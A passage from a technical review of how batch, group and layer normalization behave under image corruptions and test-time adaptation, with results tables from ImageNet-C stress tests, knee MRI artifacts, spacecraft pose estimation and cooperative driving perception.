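Mixing corruptions is a less obvious threat, because each image in the batch does need new statistics, but images with different corruptions need different ones. The example channel has a stored mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2. Suppose half of a batch is noisy and half is blurred, and the channel has mean 3 and standard deviation 3 on the noisy images and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the blurred ones. Over the whole batch, it has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2.69. The table shows the layer's output before scale and shift.

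| Statistics used | Noisy images, mean and standard deviation | Blurred images, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.00 and 1.50 | −0.50 and 0.50 |
| Whole mixed batch | 0.56 and 1.11 | −0.56 and 0.37 |
| Each corruption's own | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Pooling noisy and blurred images in one batch improves accuracy on the noisy images and slightly reduces it on the blurred ones. The overall effect depends on which corruptions are in the batch.

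Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together and recalibrated a ResNet-50, giving no weight to the frozen statistics. Top-1 error was 61.1% with frozen BN and 60.9% with recalibrated BN, whereas recalibration had gained 11.5 points when corruptions came one at a time. GN had an error of 57.3% and Fixup 56.8%. Recalibrated BN was therefore 3.6 points worse than GN on mixed corruptions, although it is well ahead of GN when corruptions come separately.

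Nado and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. When they mixed 5 or 19 types of corruption in batches of 500, recalibrated BN still beat frozen BN on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The two experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Nado and colleagues' claim is mainly about calibration, which can improve even when accuracy does not, while Schneider and colleagues counted errors. Schneider and colleagues also mixed mild corruptions with severe ones, so they applied the same pooled statistics to nearly clean images as well.

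A later experiment separates the cost of mixing from the benefit of recalibrating. Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Discover Your Neighbors*, tested a ResNet-50 at the highest severity with batches of 64, once with a single corruption in each batch and once with several. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test set | Frozen | Recalibrated, one corruption per batch | Recalibrated, mixed batches |
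|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.4 | 67.6 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 28.6 | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 25.6 | 23.4 | 18.7 |

Mixing corruptions lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 7.1 points on every test set. Recalibration had raised accuracy by more than ten points on the two CIFAR sets, so some of the gain remained. It had produced no gain on ImageNet-C, which is odd because Schneider, Benz, Burns and their coauthors all found large gains there with one corruption at a time. The frozen ResNet-50 here is also unusually accurate for this severity, so it may have been trained differently, and its ImageNet-C results should carry less weight.

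On CIFAR-10-C, the gain from recalibration also shrank as Jiang and colleagues added more types of corruption to the stream, from 11.0 points with six types to 8.4 with nine, 7.9 with twelve and 4.6 with the full set. The corruptions they added later were evidently easier, since the frozen network's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 57.4% over the same range. Recalibration helps less on easier corruptions, so the smaller gain may not be a direct effect of mixing.

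### Three networks in three difficult streams

The broadest stress test covers all three layers. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, took a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with GN and a ViT-Base transformer with LN, all from public libraries, and ran them on ImageNet-C at the highest severity in three kinds of stream:

- all 15 corruptions shuffled together, 750,000 images in total
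- one corruption, with the network receiving a single image at a time
- one corruption, with the images sorted by class, so that a batch of 64 contains only one or two classes

They compared the frozen networks with Tent and with EATA, which works like Tent but skips images with uncertain predictions and penalizes changes to important parameters. EATA needs 2,000 clean images to work out which parameters are important. They also proposed SAR, a steadier relative of Tent, and Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, extended it to SAR². The accuracies in percent are:

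| Network | Method | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | Frozen | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-50, BN | Tent | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, BN | EATA | 26.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50, GN | Frozen | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50, GN | Tent | 13.4 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, GN | EATA | 38.1 | 36.5 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-50, GN | SAR | 38.3 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
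| ResNet-50, GN | SAR² | 43.3 | 53.8 | 51.7 |
| ViT-Base, LN | Frozen | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| ViT-Base, LN | Tent | 16.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| ViT-Base, LN | EATA | 55.7 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| ViT-Base, LN | SAR | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| ViT-Base, LN | SAR² | 61.2 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

The frozen GN network leads the frozen BN network by 12.6 points, about three times the lead that Schneider and colleagues found when they trained GN themselves. Their figure averages over all five severities, and the released networks may also have been trained quite differently, so GN can't account for all 12.6 points. Comparisons between methods within one network are more trustworthy. The gap between the two networks is largest on contrast (36.3% against 5.5%), frost (47.4% against 23.4%) and snow (40.4% against 16.8%). It averages about 16 points on the three kinds of noise and about three on the blurs.

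BN performs very badly when adapted on single images or a class-sorted stream. With one image per batch, the adapted network is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. These rows combine new statistics with training, so they do not show which of the two caused the drop, but the statistics alone can cause much of it. Schneider and colleagues found that, without any training, a ResNet-50 did worse than AlexNet when it gave a single test image's statistics the same weight as the frozen ones. The sorted stream is the ImageNet counterpart of Burns and Steinhardt's one-class test. In separate experiments on Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy with BN dropped steeply once batches had fewer than eight images, and kept dropping as the class skew grew.

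They conclude that BN is a crucial obstacle to stable adaptation. Their results support this for tiny batches and skewed classes, but much less for mixed corruptions. In the mixed stream, EATA raised the BN network's accuracy by 8.8 points and the GN network's by 7.5. At severity 3, the gains were 12.9 points for BN (from 39.7% to 52.6%) and 2.1 for GN (from 54.0% to 56.1%). The GN network was still more accurate in both cases, but the BN gains show that pooled statistics from a mixed batch are poor but usable. The accumulated training is more likely what ruined the BN network under Tent in that stream.

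BN can also handle single images if the method makes a batch from each one. Test-time training updates the network on a second task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. Niu and colleagues used a batch of 20 altered copies of each test image for this task, and the BN network did well even when test images arrived one at a time. However, the network has to learn the rotation task during its original training, so the method can't work on a deployed network that was trained without it.

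### Why networks with group normalization collapse

GN and LN keep the stream from corrupting the statistics, but entropy training can still lower accuracy. Tent made the GN network less accurate in all three streams. Tent worked well on the BN network in a stream that is easy for BN, with balanced classes and Gaussian noise at the highest severity, but it left the GN network less accurate than the frozen version. In the mixed stream at severity 3, Tent lowered the GN network's accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1%, while the BN network gained slightly and the transformer rose from 53.8% to 70.2%.

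Tent's effect varied widely between corruptions, which the averages obscure. When the images came sorted by class, Tent raised the GN network's accuracy from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelation but lowered it from 33.6% to 1.8% on fog. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 47.4% to 69.3% on fog but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise.

Niu and colleagues observed one such failure on Gaussian noise. During adaptation, the GN network gave more and more images the same label, until nearly all of them had it. This outcome nearly perfectly satisfies Tent's objective because its entropy is almost zero. The gradients grew sharply around the start of the collapse and then shrank to nearly zero, after which the network could not recover. At severity 3, the gradients stayed steady and Tent worked.

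SAR tries to stop the harmful steps in three ways. It ignores images whose entropy is above 0.4 ln 1000, about 2.76, which is the entropy of an even split among 16 classes. For the rest, it lowers the worst entropy E that a small change ε to the trained parameters Θ could produce:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le 0.05}\ E(x;\Theta+\epsilon)$$

This favors parameter values around which the entropy is flat, so that one bad step does little damage. If the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low, SAR restores the original parameters. In the class-sorted stream, the GN network's accuracy was 24.6% with plain entropy training, 31.7% with the filter, and 37.0% with both the filter and the flatness term. The reset did not improve the GN network's accuracy further, but it raised the transformer's by 3.7 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from snow and frost.

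The 2025 extension looks at the features themselves. Niu and colleagues average the features of many images and ask the network to classify the average. If p is the vector of predicted probabilities over K classes, the quantity

$$I=\ln K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

is 0 when the network finds every class equally likely and ln K, or 6.9 for ImageNet, when it is certain of one. An unbiased network should have no opinion about an average of everything. On the GN network I was higher at severity 5 than at severity 3 before any adaptation began, and it grew at an increasing rate before the collapse. The features also became more correlated with one another. SAR² penalizes both tendencies, using a running average of the features for each predicted class so that it can work with one image at a time.

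SAR² gives the GN network its best results in every stream, and it seems to prevent the slow decay seen with other methods. When the 15 corruptions came one after another in class order, with no resets between them, SAR averaged 27.4% on the GN network and SAR² averaged 49.3%. Two other recent methods, DeYO and ReCAP, fell close to zero on blur and weather. SAR² also uses a learning rate four or five times that of SAR, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement. SAR² took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with 115 for SAR and 110 for Tent.

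Mixed corruptions remain the hardest stream for GN and LN under SAR². Compared with single images, accuracy is about ten points lower in the GN network and six points lower in the transformer. A single set of scale and shift parameters has to suit all 15 corruptions, which is much the same problem that BN has with its means and variances. The layers' statistics can't cause the drop, because they are computed from one image at a time.

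### Repairs that keep batch normalization

If a mixed batch contains several kinds of image, one remedy is to sort them before computing statistics. Sorting the pictures beforehand would require knowing which corruption each one has, so *Discover Your Neighbors* does it inside the network. At every BN layer, its method, DYN, takes these steps:

1. Average each channel over positions, which gives one list of channel means per image.
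2. Find each image's nearest neighbor, the image whose list points in the most similar direction.
3. Put neighbors in the same group, along with images that share a neighbor, and continue until no links are left.
4. Compute a mean and standard deviation for each group, and mix them with the frozen ones, giving the frozen ones a weight of 0.8.

No step needs labels, training or a preset number of groups. In the example above, if the groups matched the corruptions, the noisy images would leave the layer with mean 0.73 and standard deviation 1.36, and the blurred ones with −0.44 and 0.56. Both results are a little better than with frozen statistics, and improving one group does not worsen the other.

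The heavy weight on the frozen statistics compensates for small groups, which can have as few as two images. It also helps preserve class information in the deepest layers, where images seem to cluster by object rather than by corruption. If a group contains only cats, subtracting its mean would remove the signal that identifies them as cats. In the earlier example with cats at −2 and dogs at 2, normalizing a group of cats by its own mean would move them to 0, and the classifier would get half of them wrong. With a weight of 0.2 on the group's statistics, the cats move to the equivalent of −1.6, and the error is 5.5%.

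Jiang and colleagues compared DYN with a plain mixture of frozen and whole-batch statistics, again at the highest severity and with batches of 64. The accuracies are in percent:

| Test set | Mixed batches, plain mixture | Mixed batches, DYN | One corruption per batch, plain mixture | One corruption per batch, DYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 62.4 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 33.2 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
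| ImageNet-C | 21.9 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 30.0 |

DYN gains six to nine points over the plain mixture in mixed batches and one to three when each batch has one corruption, as expected if grouping helps. The two methods may weight the frozen statistics differently, though, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of grouping. DYN loses only one to three points when corruptions are mixed. On ImageNet-C, it beats the frozen network by 2.5 points, which is small compared with the usual gains from recalibrating on one corruption at a time. The test streams all varied the corruptions but kept the classes balanced, so it is unknown how DYN would perform on skewed classes, such as images from a camera that records only boats.

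Grouping adds work at every layer because the method compares every pair of images in the batch. FIND, the successor that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, has a version that reduces this work. It scores each layer on the first few batches by how far the test statistics have moved from the frozen ones, then forms groups only in the layers where they moved most. The remaining layers use one set of test statistics for the whole batch, still mixed with the frozen ones. Jiang and colleagues report a 30% gain in accuracy over earlier methods in mixed streams.

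They also found that training the parameters did not help in mixed streams. Adding SAR's updates to test-batch statistics lowered a BN network's accuracy by about 0.4%. The gradients from different corruptions conflicted and did not settle, whereas with one corruption at a time they settled after about 1,000 steps. This fits the results in *Discover Your Neighbors*, where Tent was within about a point of plain recalibration on all three test sets when batches were mixed. It fits less well with EATA's gain of 8.8 points in the 2023 study by Niu and colleagues, unless most of that gain came from the test-batch statistics.

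Two other methods for BN networks, MEMO and DDA, handle each image separately. MEMO makes altered copies of the image, adjusts the network until its predictions for the copies are confident and agree, and then restores the original weights. DDA leaves the network unchanged and uses an image generator to redraw the image in the style of the training data. In tests by Niu and colleagues, MEMO raised the BN network from 18.0% to about 24% and DDA raised it to about 27% in all three streams. Both methods are far slower than Tent. For 50,000 images on the GN network, MEMO took over 15 hours and DDA about 40, while Tent took less than two minutes.

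### Whether the test batch should count

The stress tests also raise the question of how to score these methods. Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, argue that normalizing an image with the statistics of its evaluation batch is a form of adaptation to the test data. If a benchmark allows it, the score depends on how the batches were composed as well as on the network. They found that the same model scored clearly higher when each batch came from one domain, meaning one kind of image, than when batches were mixed, but in practice nobody can choose how the batches are composed.

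Their main tests therefore use a batch-independent protocol. A method may estimate statistics on unlabelled images but must fix them before evaluation starts, so that no prediction depends on the other images in the batch. Two older forms of recalibration nearly meet this rule. Nado and colleagues reused statistics stored from an earlier batch, and Schneider and colleagues mixed a single image's own statistics with the frozen ones. Recalibration on the evaluation batch does not meet the rule, and comparing it with GN plus SAR or SAR² would be fairer than comparing it with a frozen GN network.

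The protocol reveals a drawback that standard benchmarks miss. Li Combeau and colleagues trained ResNets on a sequence of labelled domains. After each one, they adapted the network to unlabelled images from the next domain, then tested it on images from all the domains so far. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for networks that kept no old images for retraining.

| Version | Domains already learned | New domain |
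|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.6 | 30.4 |
| Adapted, with the new domain's statistics for every image | 39.3 | 56.4 |
| Adapted, with each domain's own statistics | 64.7 | 56.7 |
| DOSE | 58.6 | 55.1 |

Adaptation gained 26 points on the new domain and lost 11 on the old ones. On the domain the network had just learned, it lost 27.5 points. That loss was only 0.6 points when each domain had its own BN statistics, so nearly all of it came from sharing one set across domains. The version with separate statistics is only a reference for comparison, since it needs batches sorted by domain.

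DOSE, their own method, records the typical means and variances of the pixels and early features in each domain, and uses them to estimate the probability that each test image comes from the new domain. It applies the adaptation in proportion to that probability. DOSE matched or beat the unadapted network in all 24 settings tested. It needs images from each domain separately beforehand, which a camera exposed to fog, noise and blur within the same hour would not provide.

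## Results from medical scans, spacecraft cameras and cooperative driving

The stress tests rearranged images from the standard benchmarks, but four applied studies use different images. One uses knee scans, two use photographs of a model satellite, and one uses views from cars that share camera data. Only the knee study is about classification. The others estimate a satellite's position and angle or locate objects on a road, so their errors cannot be converted into accuracy on ImageNet-C.

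### Knee scans with scanner artifacts

Hardware faults and patient movement leave false patterns, called artifacts, in magnetic resonance images. In *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts*, Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network on clean knee scans to recognize ligament, meniscus and cartilage problems. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each type of normalization, trained each version five times, and tested the networks on scans with simulated artifacts.

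The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random scan with the problem higher than a random scan without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Artifact | Effect on the picture | Gain from GN or LN over frozen BN | Does recalibrating BN help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Wave-like stripes | 10 to 15 points at high strength | Yes |
| Rician noise | Grain, and a brighter background | 10 to 15 points at high strength | Yes |
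| Bias field | Brightness that varies smoothly across the picture | About 8 points | Little |
| Ghosting | Faint repeated copies of the knee | About 4 points | Little |
| Rigid motion | A shifted and rotated knee | None | Little |

On ImageNet-C, recalibrated BN did much better than GN when corruptions came one at a time. On the knee scans, GN and LN matched or beat recalibrated BN on most artifacts, and they needed only the scan being classified.

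The way the artifacts vary may explain part of this. Rician noise changes every scan in much the same way. It starts as random noise in two components of the raw signal, and the picture shows their combined magnitude:

$$x'=\sqrt{(x+n_1)^2+n_2^2}$$

Magnitudes cannot be negative, so the noise does not cancel out in dark areas. Where x is 0, the average of x′ is about 1.25 times the noise's standard deviation. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, black background rises to about a quarter of the maximum brightness in every scan. Because all scans share this change, recalibration can remove some of it. But Madaan and colleagues drew the strength of the ghosting at random for each scan, so no single mean and variance per channel would fit them all. GN and LN do not have this problem. This explanation is incomplete, because the number of spikes was also random and recalibration still helped there.

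Madaan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to BN's stored statistics. They found that spikes and Rician noise moved the variances in the first BN layer furthest from the stored values, and these artifacts also harmed the BN network most. Outdated statistics do not seem to be the whole problem, though, because recalibrated BN still trailed GN and LN on the bias field and ghosting. They also report that a network without normalization beat BN on some artifacts, as Galloway and colleagues found for noise on CIFAR-10-C.

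The ligament labels come from only 254 people, so a test set of 15% would include about 38 of them. Five training runs show how much the results depend on the random start of training, but not how much they would change with other patients.

### Replacing batch normalization in a pretrained spacecraft network

A spacecraft that approaches a dead satellite to repair or remove it must work out the satellite's position and orientation, together called its pose, from camera images. Labelled photographs from orbit are scarce, so engineers train neural networks on computer-generated images. The SPEED+ dataset has about 60,000 of these, all of one satellite, and two sets of real photographs of a physical model of it. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs were taken in soft light, and the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs were taken under a harsh beam that imitates the sun.

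Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, wanted a network that could keep learning from single images in orbit, which BN makes difficult. They took an EfficientNet-B0 pretrained on ImageNet with BN, replaced its BN layers with GN, and kept the learned weights, scales and shifts. They then trained it on the synthetic pictures and compared it with networks that used the same type of normalization layer throughout. The table gives the mean orientation error in degrees over three training runs.

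| Pretrained with | Trained on spacecraft with | Passes through the data | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN | BN | 30 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| BN | GN | 30 | 1.1 | 12.4 | 23.2 |
| BN | GN | 60 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| GN | GN | 30 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

The swap raised the error on real photographs to about 1.7 times its original value. Park and D'Amico write that the error more than doubled, but they quote lower starting errors than those in their table. Doubling the training time reversed only part of the increase.

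A small example shows why the inherited weights work badly with GN. Suppose two channels have means of 1 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. BN centers both on 0, so with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, a rectifier passes about half of each channel's values. If GN puts the two channels in one group, it subtracts 3 from both and divides by 2.24, which centers them on −0.89 and 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The rectifier then passes about 2% of the first channel's values and 98% of the second's. Later layers receive a very different signal even though the picture is clean, so the damage from the swap is not evidence that GN is fragile under corruption.

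The network pretrained with GN had slightly lower errors than the one with BN throughout. This difference is less certain than it looks from three runs, because they repeat only the spacecraft training and use just one pretrained network of each kind. Park and D'Amico pretrained the GN network themselves but took the BN one from a public library. Pretraining methods can matter more than the normalization layer. Two transformers with the same design, both using LN and pretrained on ImageNet, had sunlamp errors of 13.2 and 8.8 degrees because their pretraining recipes differed, a gap more than twice the 1.7 degrees between GN and BN.

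In practice, it is better to choose the normalization layer before pretraining, but pretraining is slow. Even this small network took more than 100 hours to pretrain with GN on two graphics processors. Networks with BN can also do well on the real photographs. Among networks with about 40 million parameters, an EfficientNet with BN had a sunlamp error of 5.2 degrees, compared with 8.1 for a transformer with LN, although the two differ in much more than normalization.

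### Better poses without better confidence

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, tested recalibration, which Park and D'Amico did not try. He used the same photographs as they did but a simpler network, a ResNet-50 that outputs the pose directly. He trained only its last stage and output layers on synthetic pictures. He then recomputed the last stage's BN statistics on half of each set of real photographs, without labels, and tested on the other half.

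Dolgov also used split conformal prediction to attach a margin of error to each prediction. He measured each network's rotation errors on 1,000 new synthetic pictures and found the angle that about 90% of the errors stayed within, which was 26 to 33 degrees, depending on the network. Every prediction then gets a cone of that size, meant to contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The method guarantees this rate on average if the test pictures are like those used to set the angle, and on further synthetic pictures the cones did contain the true orientation about 90% of the time.

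The next table averages Dolgov's results over six networks, three trained with altered brightness, blur and noise and three without.

| Test photographs | BN statistics | Rotation error | Position error, as a share of distance | Cones containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | Frozen | 62° | 16% | 30% |
| Lightbox | Recalibrated | 57° | 14% | 33% |
| Sunlamp | Frozen | 87° | 33% | 12% |
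| Sunlamp | Recalibrated | 78° | 20% | 16% |

Recalibration lowered the rotation error of all six networks on both sets, but it closed only a small part of the gap to synthetic pictures, where the error was 18 degrees. Position estimates improved more under harsh light. Two of the six networks estimated position worse than a fixed guess before recalibration, and all six were clearly better than a fixed guess afterwards.

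Even the best network's cones still contained the true orientation in only 40% of lightbox photographs and 20% of sunlamp ones. The two kinds of calibration measure different things, so this result need not conflict with the image benchmarks, where recalibration roughly halved the calibration error.

A classifier computes its confidence for each image from its own activations, so new BN statistics change the confidence along with the label. The width of Dolgov's cone is set in advance from errors on synthetic pictures, so new statistics change only the predicted pose. If the rotation error on a photograph falls from 70 degrees to 60, the true rotation is still far outside a 30-degree cone.

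This network does not produce its own confidence estimates, so the poor coverage does not show that recalibration fails to improve such estimates. To set the right cone size, Dolgov would need either labelled real photographs, which a spacecraft in orbit does not have, or a good estimate of how the real and synthetic pictures differ.

Both measures can also look good for a useless model. Nado and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every class the same probability can have a very low calibration error even though its accuracy is no better than chance. When Dolgov trained only the output layers, the cones contained the true orientation in 53% to 76% of real photographs, but each cone covered about half of all possible orientations.

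Another of his tests shows that matching the statistics to the data does not always help. He recomputed the statistics in every BN layer of the ImageNet-pretrained network on synthetic spacecraft pictures, kept the convolutional weights fixed, and trained new output layers on the result. The error rose from 59 to 80 degrees on synthetic pictures and also rose on both sets of real photographs. He does not explain why. Every picture shows the same satellite, often against a dark background, so the new means may remove information about the object, much as they do in a batch with only one class.

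Dolgov recorded his predictions and decision rules for the recalibration test before he looked at the results, which makes selective reporting less likely. However, the study covers only one satellite and one simple network, with three training runs per setting. The network's errors on real photographs are several times as large as those of Park and D'Amico's networks, which received pictures cropped around the satellite. Recalibrating only the last stage is also a limited test, because recalibrating the early layers gave most of the benefit in Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

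### Cars that share camera features

Cars can detect objects hidden behind obstacles by exchanging information. In one common design, each car runs its camera images through the same network to produce a map of features seen from above, then sends the map to the other cars. The receiving car combines the maps and marks the objects around it. If fog covers only one car's cameras, the images no longer all have the same corruption, as in the mixed streams used to test classifiers.

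In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset in which every car has four cameras. They corrupted the sending cars' images and left the receiving car's images clean. They measured average precision, which is higher when the network finds more objects and produces fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover together.

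One of their networks, AttFuse, scored 56.8 with clean partners and 38.3 with no partners. When the partners were in severe fog and the BN statistics were frozen, it scored 37.3, slightly worse than with no partners.

Recalibrating on all the cars' images together can harm even the clean car. Suppose the example channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the clean car, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 on a foggy partner. If each car supplies half the images, the pooled mean is 2 and the pooled standard deviation is 2.74. After normalization, the clean car's values have a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.73, instead of the 0 and 1 that frozen statistics would give.

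Wang and colleagues measured the harm by normalizing the cars' feature maps together, then discarding the partners' maps and detecting objects from the clean car's maps alone. The detection score fell from 38.3 to between 31.6 and 34.7, depending on the corruption. Normalizing with a clean partner lowered the score by only 0.9 points, so most of the loss came from the partner's corruption.

AgentNorm, the proposed repair, keeps frozen statistics for the receiving car and computes new ones for its partners from the current images. It needs no labels or training. The table gives AttFuse's scores at the highest severity. In the "separate" version, the receiving car also used its own new statistics when all cars had the same corruption.

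| Corruption | Partners corrupted, frozen | Partners corrupted, pooled | Partners corrupted, separate | All corrupted, pooled | All corrupted, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 37.3 | 40.7 | 52.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Motion blur | 36.5 | 42.9 | 49.8 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Brightness | 42.4 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Black rectangle over half the image | 39.9 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Across four networks, separate statistics beat pooled ones by 5.5 to 12.9 points under fog and motion blur. The advantage disappeared when every car had the same corruption, which is good evidence that separate statistics help by not mixing different conditions. They did not reliably help with the black rectangle, which removes part of the scene, and on three of the four networks they did worse than frozen ones.

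As in classifiers, the early layers mattered most. Applying AgentNorm only in the layers that process camera images gave 51.9 under fog, almost the full benefit. Applying it only in the later layers that process the overhead map gave 31.4, worse than leaving all the statistics frozen.

Wang and colleagues also tried using new statistics only when a partner's first-layer statistics had moved unusually far from the stored ones. Under motion blur, this rule switched to new statistics for only 5% of AttFuse's partner views, and the score was 37.0 instead of 49.8. The size of the first-layer shift is therefore a poor test of whether recalibration is needed, because recalibration can help a lot even when the shift is small.

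The experiment does not fully test the use of separate statistics for each car. When a scene had several partners, Wang and colleagues normalized them as one group, which was reasonable because they all had the same corruption. Nobody has shown how well the method works when one partner is in fog and another has a blurred camera. The experiment also used only one released version of each of the four networks, so the results show that the gain holds across designs but not how much it would vary if the same design were retrained.

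Wang and colleagues added artificial corruption to the roadside images in DAIR-V2X-C, a dataset of real images from cars and roadside cameras. Separate statistics beat pooled ones in all ten conditions, but the network was very weak, scoring 10.8 on clean images. Under severe fog, it scored 1.5 with frozen statistics, 2.1 with pooled ones and 5.9 with separate ones.
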